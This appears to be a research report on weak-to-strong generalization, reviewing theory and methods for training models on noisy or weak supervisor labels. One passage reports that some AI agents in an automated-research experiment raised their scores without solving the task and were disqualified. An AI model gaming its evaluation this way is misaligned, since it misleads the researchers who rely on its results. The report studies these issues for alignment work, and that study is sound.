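|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student's usual ceiling, from correct labels | 86.3% |
| Items that either the ceiling model or the supervisor gets right | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of 3.3/7.1, or about 46%, with the usual ceiling and 33% with the higher ceiling. The supervisor was more accurate than the untrained student because it had already been fine-tuned on the task, so "weak" here refers to its size and potential.

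Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing a supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives a theoretical example in which the supervisors' errors stay the same size but change direction relative to what the student can represent. Weighting the supervisors by accuracy would give each the same weight as before, even though the weighting that is best for the student has changed.

Suitable supervisors may become harder to find as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and question difficulty explained little of it. But the study only compared models of similar accuracy with each other, so it does not show that a much weaker supervisor would share a strong student's mistakes.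 The finding applies more directly to developers who plan to use one leading model to label data for another.

### Wrong answers in training for reasoning

Many reasoning models learn by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with a stored answer. Training makes matching solutions more likely and the others less likely. The stored answer serves as the supervisor's label, but a wrong stored answer affects training only if the model sometimes produces it.

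In a common version of the method, the size of each push depends on how a solution's reward compares with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

push = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the stored answer to a problem is wrong and the model makes eight attempts. If none matches the stored answer, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. If three match, each of those gets a weight of about +1.29 in the update. The other five each get −0.77, including any that reached the right answer.

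In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both situations on a base model, Qwen3-4B, with 800 mathematics problems. They replaced some of the stored answers either with text that the model was very unlikely to write or with wrong answers that it had just produced. The table shows its average scores on six mathematics tests and three tests of science and general knowledge. Before training, it averaged 24.8% on the mathematics tests and 27.7% on the others.

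| Wrong answers in training | Mathematics, answers it would not write | Mathematics, its own wrong answers | Other subjects, answers it would not write | Other subjects, its own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

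Training on the model's own wrong answers reduced its performance more than training on the other kind at every error rate, and at 90% it left the model worse than before training. When 90% of the answers were wrong in the other way, the model still improved a good deal, although only 80 problems had correct answers. In mathematics, the difference between the two kinds was small at intermediate error rates.

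The copying also developed over time. With half the stored answers wrong, the model's accuracy at first rose about as fast on the mislabelled problems as on the others, but later it fell behind on the mislabelled ones. Training on weak labels followed a similar course in the OpenAI experiments.

Some earlier papers reported that this kind of training works almost as well when all the stored answers are wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the data behind one such claim and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program failed to match equivalent answers written in different forms.

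After removing these, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers. The model scored 8.5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests than it did after training on correct answers. It did no better than a version rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format, which suggests that any improvement from wrong answers came from learning the format. Learning the format may also explain part of the improvement that Yang, Zhu and colleagues saw at high error rates.

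The wrong answers in this experiment came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, so the supervisor and the student had the same weaknesses. The model earned far more reward on this data than on correct data because it often gave the same wrong answers again. Training on them also reduced the number of problems it could solve when given several attempts at each.

Random answers were even worse. When Zhu and Kang replaced every stored answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model fell 6.7 to 27.8% below its starting level. Students did learn past random errors in other experiments, but most labels there were still correct, and here almost none were. The formula for the push may explain why the model got worse instead of staying the same. If one of 16 attempts happens to match the random number, it gets a push of 3.9 however bad its reasoning, so the model would learn from lucky guesses.

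Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes made by people. BIRD is a dataset of questions paired with database queries that should answer them, but human annotators wrote many of the queries incorrectly. Zhu and Kang took 600 of these pairs and corrected 372. Across five base models, training on the original pairs gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. Some of the loss may come from models learning the annotators' habitual mistakes, and some from wasted examples, where the query was so wrong that no attempt by the model could match it.

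## What theory says about learning past a supervisor's errors

Suppose a supervisor labels 70% of film reviews correctly, and a student gives each new review the label that the supervisor gave most often to 11 near-identical ones. If the supervisor errs independently each time, the student is right whenever at least six of the 11 labels are right, which happens about 92% of the time. If the supervisor instead always mislabels the same 30% of reviews, such as sarcastic ones, all 11 labels are wrong whenever the new review is of that kind. The student then stays at 70% however many examples it gets.

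Many supervisors fall between these extremes. All four in this table have the same overall accuracy:

| Supervisor's accuracy on different kinds of review | Overall | Student, majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every kind | 70% | 92% |
| 90% on three quarters of the kinds, 10% on the rest | 70% | 75% |
| 100% on seven tenths of the kinds, 0% on the rest | 70% | 70% |
| 100% on half the kinds, 40% on the rest | 70% | 62% |

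As the number of examples grows, the student's accuracy approaches the share of kinds on which the supervisor is right more than half the time. In the last row that share is 50%, so the student ends up less accurate than its labels.

The example also assumes that the student treats the 11 reviews as similar. A student that memorised each label separately would only reproduce the supervisor's labels. Theorists studying weak-to-strong generalization therefore look for something that keeps the student from fitting the supervisor's errors.

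### A bound from disagreement

One candidate is a limit on what the student can express. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students that predict numbers, such as essay scores. They measured the distance between two predictors by the average squared difference:

*d*(*f*, *g*) = average of (*f* − *g*)² over all inputs.

Let *T* be the truth, *W* the supervisor's predictions and *S* the student's. The student has a set of functions to choose from, and it picks the one closest to *W*. Assume that the set contains *T* and that it is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. Then

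*d*(*S*, *T*) ≤ *d*(*W*, *T*) − *d*(*S*, *W*).

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus their disagreement.

To prove this, move *S* a small step towards *T*, to *S* + *t*(*T* − *S*). Convexity keeps the new function in the set, so it cannot be closer to *W* than *S* is. Its distance from *W* is

*d*(*S*, *W*) + 2*t* × average of (*S* − *W*)(*T* − *S*) + *t*² *d*(*S*, *T*).

For very small *t* the last term is negligible, so the average in the middle term cannot be negative. Now write *T* − *W* as (*T* − *S*) + (*S* − *W*) and square it:

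*d*(*W*, *T*) = *d*(*S*, *T*) + *d*(*S*, *W*) + 2 × average of (*S* − *W*)(*T* − *S*).

The last term is at least zero, so dropping it gives the bound. Geometrically, the triangle *WST* has an angle of at least 90 degrees at *S*, so the side from *W* to *T* is the longest.

Suppose three similar essays each deserve a 3, and the supervisor gives them 2, 3 and 7. A student that must give similar essays the same score gives each a 4, the average of the supervisor's scores. The supervisor's mean squared error is 5.67, and the mean squared difference between the student's and supervisor's scores is 4.67. The student's mean squared error is 5.67 minus 4.67, or 1. If the supervisor had given every essay a 4, the student would have copied those scores and had the same error as the supervisor.

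Charikar and colleagues tested the relation on properties of molecules such as solubility, with a chemistry language model as the student and much smaller models as supervisors. The gain closely matched the disagreement. They also used the bound to choose among eight supervisors, picking the one whose error minus disagreement was smallest. This found the best supervisor on two of the three datasets. On the third, the chosen supervisor's student had an error of 5.00, while the best student had an error of 3.84. Some of the calculated limits were negative, which is impossible for a squared error, so the assumptions did not hold exactly. Choosing a supervisor this way also requires knowing its true error, and anyone with the correct labels to measure that could test the students directly.

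Convexity holds if fine-tuning changes only a model's last layer. It generally fails when fine-tuning changes all the weights, as in most of the OpenAI language experiments, because the average of two networks' predictions may not match the predictions of any single network of the same size. This may not matter much, since the gain still matched the disagreement in simulations where Charikar and colleagues broke convexity. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to the usual loss for classification and partly relaxes the convexity requirement by letting the student average several strong models.

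A more serious limitation is that the bound guarantees no improvement over the supervisor for a student that can express the supervisor's errors. Such a student's set of functions contains *W*, so the closest function to *W* is *W* itself, and the disagreement is zero. If a larger student simply had more functions to choose from, it would fit the supervisor more closely than a smaller one, but Burns and colleagues found the opposite. The bound can explain their result only if the larger model's features suit the task better, so that it can easily express the truth but not the supervisor's mistakes.

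### Learning the truth before the errors

A student that can express the supervisor's errors may still avoid them if its training stops early. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed this for two-layer networks. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only how the second layer combines the first layer's units. The student has many more units than the supervisor. The supervisor learns from unlimited correct labels, so all its errors come from having too few units. The student learns only from the supervisor's labels, and neither network is pre-trained, yet the student can become more accurate than the supervisor.

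Training improves the student's fit in small steps, and most of the early improvement comes from broad patterns. A student trained on film reviews would first learn that praise goes with "positive", and only much later learn the many small oddities in the supervisor's labels. Stopping training in between keeps the main pattern and leaves out most of the oddities. In these networks, the share of a pattern that the student has learned by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*ψt*), where *ψ* is the pattern's strength in the student's features.

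Early stopping can reduce the student's squared error to as little as *L*², where *L* is the supervisor's error and always predicting zero has an error of 1. Because the supervisor has too few units, its best fit shrinks the truth. Its labels equal 1 − *L* times the truth, plus unrelated errors with an average square of *L* − *L*². Early stopping can keep the student from learning the unrelated errors, but it cannot correct the shrinkage. The student therefore still misses a share *L* of the truth, which leaves a squared error of *L*².

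With *L* = 0.1, suppose the truth is a pattern of strength 1 and the unrelated errors have strength 0.01:

| Training time | Share of main pattern learned | Share of error patterns learned | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.186 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.011 |
| 50 | 100% | 39% | 0.024 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.099 |

At time 5 the student's error is close to the limit of 0.01. If training never stops, it returns to 0.1, the same as the supervisor's.

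Medvedev and colleagues also proved a lower limit of order *L*² for a much broader class of models, including students with pre-trained features. Oliveira and Paquette showed in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (October 2026) that students with a standard type of unit can reach this order when the truth consists of patterns of a single level of complexity. Their result depends on an unproved assumption that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, though their simulations agree closely with it.

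When the truth mixes simple and complex patterns, the best stopping times for them can conflict. By the time the student learns a faint complex pattern, it has also begun to copy the supervisor's errors of similar complexity. In one such case the student's error is of order *L*^(5/3), which for *L* = 0.001 is 0.00001 instead of 0.000001, ignoring constant factors. Early stopping also cannot recover any part of the truth that is too complex for the supervisor to represent. The best stopping time itself depends on the truth, which is unknown in practice.

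A student can also outperform its supervisor without early stopping. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, both are the same kind of linear model, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student can do better than the supervisor if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. Below that range the labels contain too little of the truth, and above it the student can reproduce the supervisor's errors. Some combinations of noise and features produce two such ranges, with a gap between them where the student does worse. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* reports that with suitable regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme weights, learning from a weak supervisor can make test error fall at a faster rate.

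### Labels close to random guessing

If *L* is close to 1, so is *L*². Medvedev and colleagues therefore concluded that a student cannot reach a small error by learning from a supervisor barely better than chance. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, seem to have proved that it can. In their model, as the amount of data grows, a student with enough weak labels approaches 100% accuracy even though its supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%.

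Majority voting can overcome a supervisor's errors when they are independent. If a supervisor is right 51% of the time, a majority over about 13,500 labels is right 99% of the time. Wu and Sahai's case is harder because the supervisor's errors follow a rule that the student could reproduce exactly. The student fits every weak label in its training data, but its features give more weight to the truth than the supervisor's features do. The labels' weak correlation with the truth adds up in one direction, while the errors are spread over a very large number of other directions.

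The student's score for a new item is then *λ* times the true signal plus random noise of size 1, and its accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(*λ*)/π.

This gives 53% for *λ* = 0.1, 75% for *λ* = 1 and 97% for *λ* = 10. Under the theorem's conditions, adding weak labels raises *λ*.

The two results are compatible because they use different measures of error. Suppose the correct labels are +1 and −1, and a student always predicts 1% of the correct value. Its predictions always have the right sign, so its accuracy is 100%, but its squared error is 0.99², or about 0.98. A supervisor with almost no skill can therefore teach a student which of two labels to choose without teaching it to predict their numerical values accurately.

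Wu and Sahai's result also requires the student's features to emphasise the true labels before it trains on the weak ones, so much of what the student needs must come from pre-training. In simulations where the supervisor learned from 50 correct labels, the student's accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels, with no sudden jump to 100%. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the supervisor once the weak labels far outnumber the student's features.

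### When the student's data differ from the supervisor's

A supervisor's mistakes may depend on something irrelevant to the task. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so an image classifier may rely on the background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* analyses how the share of unusual images, such as a cow on sand, affects the student. Let *a* be that share in the data that trained the supervisor, and *b* the share in the images that the supervisor labels for the student. Suppose that half the test images are unusual, that weak labels are plentiful, and that the two models represent backgrounds in entirely different ways. In suitable units, the theory then gives

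supervisor's error = *p* + (0.5 − *a*)²*D*

student's error = 1 + (*b* − *a*)²*D*,

where *D* measures how different the two kinds of background look to the supervisor, and *p* grows with the number of background features it uses.

With *a* = 0.4, *p* = 3 and *D* = 50, the supervisor's error is 3.5. The student's error is 1 if *b* is also 0.4, and 1.5 if *b* is 0.5. But if only 10% of the student's images are unusual, its error is 5.5, and more weak labels will not bring it below the supervisor's. In this case the student in effect averages the supervisor's errors over the backgrounds in its own data. That average is smallest when each background is as common in the student's data as it was in the supervisor's training data.

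Tests on four image datasets showed the same pattern. Some supervisors had learned from data in which at most 5% of the images were unusual. Their students outperformed them when the unlabelled data had equally few unusual images, but this advantage shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced. Collecting balanced images to offset a supervisor's bias could therefore make the student worse.

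### What a supervisor is worth to a given student

*Accuracy Is Not Value* divides a supervisor's squared error into a part that the student can express, and so copies, and a part that it cannot express, and so filters out. For a student that fits the labels as closely as its fixed features allow,

student's error = *A* + copied part

gain over the supervisor = filtered part − *A*,

where *A* is the error the student would have after training on correct labels. The disagreement bound covers the case in which *A* is zero.

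Suppose *A* is zero and a developer can choose between two supervisors. One has an error of 10, of which the student can express 1. The other has an error of 4, of which the student can express 3. The student does better with the less accurate supervisor, ending up with an error of 1 instead of 3. In an example from the paper, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

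Comparing predictions without correct answers cannot settle the matter. The paper illustrates this with three coin tosses, *u*, *z* and *v*, each worth +1 or −1. A supervisor predicts 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student's features do not include *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*, and its disagreement with the supervisor is 1. The truth is either *u*/2 + *v* or the exact opposite:

| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
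|---|---|---|---|
| *u*/2 + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −*u*/2 − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

Each model makes the same predictions in both cases, so the developer cannot use unlabelled data, however much there is, to decide between the student and the supervisor. The disagreement bound would give a gain of at least 1 in both cases. It fails in the first row because the truth depends on *v*, which the student cannot express.

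A modest number of correct labels can help a developer decide how much weight to give each supervisor. With *m* supervisors, the choice depends on at most *m* − 1 unknown numbers, however large the student is. If the average squared label is at most 1, then with five supervisors and 100 correct labels, imperfect weights add at most 4/100 to the expected squared error. These guarantees cover linear students and squared error, and the paper tests them only on synthetic data.

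### Prompts and students that model their supervisor

Most of the theory has similar restrictions. *From Linear to Nonlinear* notes that most results concern abstract, linear or random-feature models. It goes beyond these by studying a small nonlinear student that learns from a linear supervisor, but this setup is still far from fine-tuning a large language model.

None of these theories covers in-context learning, because they explain a student's resistance to errors by limits on its training, and a prompt with five labels involves no training. The Bayesian account does cover prompts, but it doesn't explain the effect of model size.

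Like the linear model of Shi and colleagues, the linear students that start from zero have no prior, so reversing the labels reverses their predictions. This helps explain how one learner can adopt a reversed rule, which is as simple as the true one, and still filter out a supervisor's scattered mistakes. It does not explain why larger models follow flipped labels more than small ones do.

We also cannot tell from these theories when a student will learn to predict its supervisor. Early stopping helps only if the supervisor's errors are harder to learn than the truth, which may not hold for a student that already predicts people well. If the error patterns in the early-stopping example have a strength of 1 instead of 0.01, the student learns the errors as fast as the truth, and its error is never lower than the supervisor's, no matter when training stops.

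## Methods for supervising with examples that may be wrong

A developer often knows that some labels are wrong but not which ones. Correcting them requires information besides the labels, and most of the methods below take this information from the student's prior.

### Rewarding the student's own answers

In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss for each example is the *cross-entropy* between the student's probability *s* for a label and the supervisor's probability *w*. For a given *w*, cross-entropy is lowest when *s* = *w*, so training pulls the student towards the supervisor whether or not the supervisor is right. Burns and colleagues added a term that pulls the student towards its own answer:

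loss = (1 − α) × CE(*s*, *w*) + α × CE(*s*, *ŝ*).

CE stands for cross-entropy, and *ŝ* is the student's own probability rounded to 0 or 1. Adding the terms gives the same result as training the student on one blended target:

target = (1 − α)*w* + α*ŝ*.

The supervisor might give the sarcastic review "Oh good, three more hours of people staring at rain" a 0.7 probability of being positive, while the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0.

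| Weight α | Target for "positive" | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | moves towards "positive" |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | less sure, but still answers "negative" |
| 0.75 | 0.175 | slightly surer of "negative" |

Once α reaches 0.5, even a supervisor that assigns "positive" a probability of 1 cannot raise the target for this review above 0.5. Burns and colleagues increased α steadily from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the student initially learned mainly from the labels. For this review, a large student's target drops below 0.5 after about 8% of training. If the student has already switched to "positive" by then, the added term reinforces the mistake.

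Burns and colleagues set the cut-off for rounding so that exactly half the examples in each batch round up, instead of fixing it at 0.5. This keeps the student from becoming confident that every review is positive. The method requires knowing roughly how common each label is and is practical only when there are few possible labels. Adjusting the cut-off made little difference in most cases but helped substantially in a few.

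The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. On many tasks the student recovered almost the whole gap. In a few of the most successful cases, its answers matched the correct ones more often than they matched the labels it was trained on.

The method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, and it helped little or did harm when the supervisor and student were close in size. It failed on some tasks where larger models did worse even with correct labels. PGR barely rose above zero when the prompt included the supervisor's verdict. The team's best results for chess and human preferences came from other methods.

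For the task of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" first trained the student to predict the text of the replies, without showing it which ones people had preferred. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. PGR is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and a ceiling model, a strong model trained on correct labels, that the student closes. The gain held even when the ceiling model had received the same extra training. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text itself may have helped the student.

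### Smaller steps and selected labels

*Bootstrapping* divides a large gap between supervisor and student into smaller ones. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for the next. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models in chess, where the performance gap recovered (PGR) had been high for small gaps and low for large ones. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the final student instead of levelling off. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on the preference task, where PGR had not fallen as the gap grew.

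A developer can also discard doubtful labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident in. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70 to 80% were.

*Trust Functions* describes a filter that does not rely on the supervisor's stated confidence. A small network reads the numbers in the supervisor's last layer as it finishes an answer and estimates whether that answer is right. The researchers trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, then used it to choose labels on five other sets. One supervisor, a 1-billion-parameter model, answered only 43.1% of the questions correctly. Its student, with 13 billion parameters, scored as follows:

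| Training of the student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Weak labels chosen by the filter | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

The filter recovered almost all the benefit of correct labels, even though every label came from a model that was usually wrong. It worked less well when the task's format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs correct labels for a similar task, so it is most useful when people can check easy questions but not hard ones.

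### Starting from random labels

Demonstrations can be repaired too. Bodner's finding that wrong examples do more damage than missing ones suggests that checking a pool of examples by hand is worthwhile, but the checker has to know better than whoever labelled them. Liu, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, used the model itself as the checker. Their method takes the finding that random labels often do little harm and builds on it in four steps:

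1. Write demonstrations with labels drawn at random. For mathematics problems, write solutions in the right format with invalid reasoning.
2. Use this prompt to have the model answer a larger set of unlabelled questions, and record its confidence in each answer.
3. Keep the most confident answers, with equal numbers for each label.
4. Put them in the prompt as the new demonstrations and repeat.

For classification, confidence is the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics, the model writes ten solutions, and its confidence is the share that reach the most common answer. The table shows average results for Llama-3-8B, measured by macro-F1 for classification and accuracy for mathematics. The two classification rows use 16 demonstrations.

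| Tasks | No demonstrations | Random or invalid demonstrations | Correct demonstrations | Zero-to-Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 classification tasks | 40.7% | 43.8% | 61.1% | 61.4% |
| 2 tasks with 28 and 77 labels | 21.4% | 2.5% | 29.1% | 33.4% |
| 2 sets of mathematics problems | 53.5% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 64.2% |

Random labels did very badly when there were many possible labels, but the method recovered even when it started from them. It did less well with Mistral-7B on mathematics, scoring 49.0%, compared with 53.4% for correct demonstrations.

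Zero-to-Strong selected its examples, while the correctly labelled classification examples were drawn at random. Liu and colleagues suggest that the selection explains why the method beat correct demonstrations, so the result does not show that the model's labels were better than the correct ones. The model's confidence in the chosen examples rose until it levelled off, but their accuracy fluctuated and sometimes fell, so rising confidence was not proof of progress.

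The starting demonstrations must be relevant to their questions. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B scored 44.3% with no demonstrations and 55.0% with correct ones. When Liu and colleagues started with solutions whose reasoning and answers were all wrong, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 50.9% over four rounds. When they started with solutions unrelated to the questions, accuracy was 3.9% at first and 2.8% after four rounds. With accuracy that low, even the most confident answers were presumably nearly all wrong, so the examples carried into each new round were bad too. The method also requires questions with a single right answer, because it cannot otherwise measure confidence.

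### Searching for labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* judges a whole set of labels at once. Its method, *internal coherence maximization*, looks for labels that a base model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. The score for a set of labels is

score = α × (sum of log probabilities) − (number of contradictions).

Each log probability measures how well the model predicts one label when all the other labelled examples are in its prompt. The weight α balances the two parts and is unrelated to the α in the confidence loss. Labels contradict each other if, for example, they mark two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct.

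The four film reviews from the beginning of the report show why the score needs both parts. The probabilities here are invented:

| Labels | Probability of each label, given the other three | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | −0.42 |
| Random | 0.50 | −2.77 |
| Flipped | 0.60 | −2.04 |
| All identical | 0.95 | −0.21 |

Identical labels are the easiest to predict, so the sum of log probabilities alone would be highest if every review were labelled positive. Checking for contradictions rules this out if the task is to compare reviews in pairs, because "A is more favourable than B" and "B is more favourable than A" cannot both be true. But a set with every label flipped has no more contradictions than the correct set. It scores lower only because the model's prior makes flipped labels harder to predict, so the search depends on that prior to tell the right answers from their opposites.

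Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually. It starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To help it escape from poor early choices, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. When the researchers made all the initial labels wrong on one task, accuracy fell only moderately.

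They then trained or prompted Llama models with the resulting labels:

| Task | Correct labels | Labels from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |

Human annotators were only 60% accurate on the blog posts, so training on their labels would have limited the model's performance. On a fourth task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies, labels from the search gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for labels from individual annotators.

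The researchers also used a variant of the search to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4, and compared it with one trained the same way on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better.

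Later work suggests that these benchmarks were fairly easy. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a model's own predictions as demonstrations for a second round of predictions, much as Zero-to-Strong does. This worked nearly as well as training on a few thousand correct labels. For preferences between chatbot replies, prompting with a single randomly labelled demonstration scored within a point of prompting with correct demonstrations.

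Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the original search. On the preference data, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without correct labels would not have known when to stop.

Fine-tuning on correct labels also outperformed the unsupervised methods on two datasets with over ten times as many training examples. It gained about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods gained little or fell to 50 to 55%. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* suggests that larger training runs teach a model something new instead of only bringing out what it already knows, and a model's own labels can do little to help with that.

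A model's answers after seeing demonstrations can also serve as training labels. Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision*, gave Llama 3 a prompt with 16 demonstrations and had it label 100 further examples. They then trained a small set of added weights so that the same model gave similar answers without the demonstrations. The trained version beat the prompted one by 2.6 to 11.9 points, depending on the task. The demonstrations were correctly labeled, so the model was overcoming its own errors in using the prompt, not wrong labels.

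### Methods found by AI agents

Wen and colleagues had AI agents work on preferences between chatbot replies. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the methods that two of the researchers had tuned. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel, each given a different broad starting direction. They shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000. Some agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

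One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates for each example how likely the supervisor's label is to be wrong. It begins with the strong model's untrained opinion of which reply is better, collected with several wordings and with the replies in both orders. A statistical model then estimates the supervisor's error rate from features of each example, such as the supervisor's confidence and the stability of the strong model's opinion. Bayes' rule combines the two:

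P(A is better, given the label) ∝ P(label, given that A is better) × P(A is better).

Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers B. The result depends on how often the supervisor makes mistakes on examples of this kind:

| Supervisor's error rate | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 80% |

When there is a disagreement, a reliable supervisor's label prevails, and a label from a supervisor that only guesses has no influence. The student trains on the resulting probabilities, its new predictions help revise the estimated error rates, and the cycle runs twice. By contrast, the confidence loss gives every label the same weight at a given point in training.

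The method has no correct labels from which to measure the supervisor's errors, so it chooses the error rates that best explain the weak labels, given the strong model's predictions. If the strong model is confidently wrong about one kind of reply, the method will overestimate the error rate of a supervisor that labels those replies correctly.

Other methods from the agents also used the strong model as a reference. One of them, which achieved a PGR of 0.75, kept the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the strong model's internal representation of the text. A label fitted well if, for instance, similar examples had the same label.

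The methods did not always carry over to new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. This second method relied heavily on the strong model's answers before training, which were much poorer for code.

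The error-estimating method added only 0.5 points with production data, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The team had asked the model only for an immediate choice between A and B, and they suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better.

Agents can improve a method quickly only when they have a score to aim for. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten other problems and acknowledges that it is also limited to tasks that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Wen and colleagues could calculate PGR because they had the correct answers, which a developer supervising a more capable model would often lack.

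### When to trust the student

All the methods that rely on the student's prior assume that the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. In a task with two labels, let *D* be the share of items on which they disagree, and *q* the share of those on which the student is right. Then

student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy = *D*(2*q* − 1).

Siding with the student therefore raises accuracy only if *q* is above one half. In the earlier example, the student had 75.5% accuracy and the supervisor had 70%. They disagreed on 12.5 of every 100 items, and the student was right on nine of those, so *q* was 72% and the gain was 5.5 points.

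The assumption is reasonable for facts that the student has learned. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.8 to the popular misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The student was trained on many corrections of this claim and gives it 0.1. With α at 0.75, the confidence loss sets a target of 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2, so the student continues to label the claim false. This is the right result because the developer wants true answers.

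Labels can also express a rule that the student could not have guessed. Suppose reviewers label 100 programs as safe or dangerous. They miss subtle flaws in 12 of them, and they deliberately label 3 others "dangerous" because these write customers' names to a log file, which their company forbids. The student's prior is that such logging is harmless. If every disagreement goes the student's way, the results are:

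| | Reviewers | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 12 programs with subtle flaws | all wrong | all right |
| 3 programs that log names | all right | all wrong |
| 85 other programs | all right | all right |
| Accuracy | 88% | 97% |

If training on correct labels would give 100%, the student's PGR is 9/12, or 75%. The student gets this high score despite having dropped the company's rule entirely. Because *q* is 80%, the assumption holds on average, but it fails on every program where the reviewers were trying to change the student's behaviour.

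The methods above would tend to produce this result. If the student gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.1 for a program that logs names, the confidence loss sets a target of 0.25, even when the reviewers are certain. The error-estimating method gives "dangerous" a probability of about 0.21 if it estimates the reviewers' error rate at 30%. Repeated disagreement about logging would probably raise the estimated error rate and further reduce the labels' influence. Zero-to-Strong and the search for coherent labels would not use the reviewers' labels at all. The confidence loss might preserve a simple and common rule if the student learned it early in training, while α was small. But the language tasks used to test the loss mostly cover things a large model already understands, so they do not show how often this would happen.

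*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tests its method on a preference that the model could not know. The researchers made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun", and counted that one as better. They told the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better. The labels from the method's search were no more accurate than chance. A few labelled pairs could have conveyed the preference, but the method is designed to work without them.

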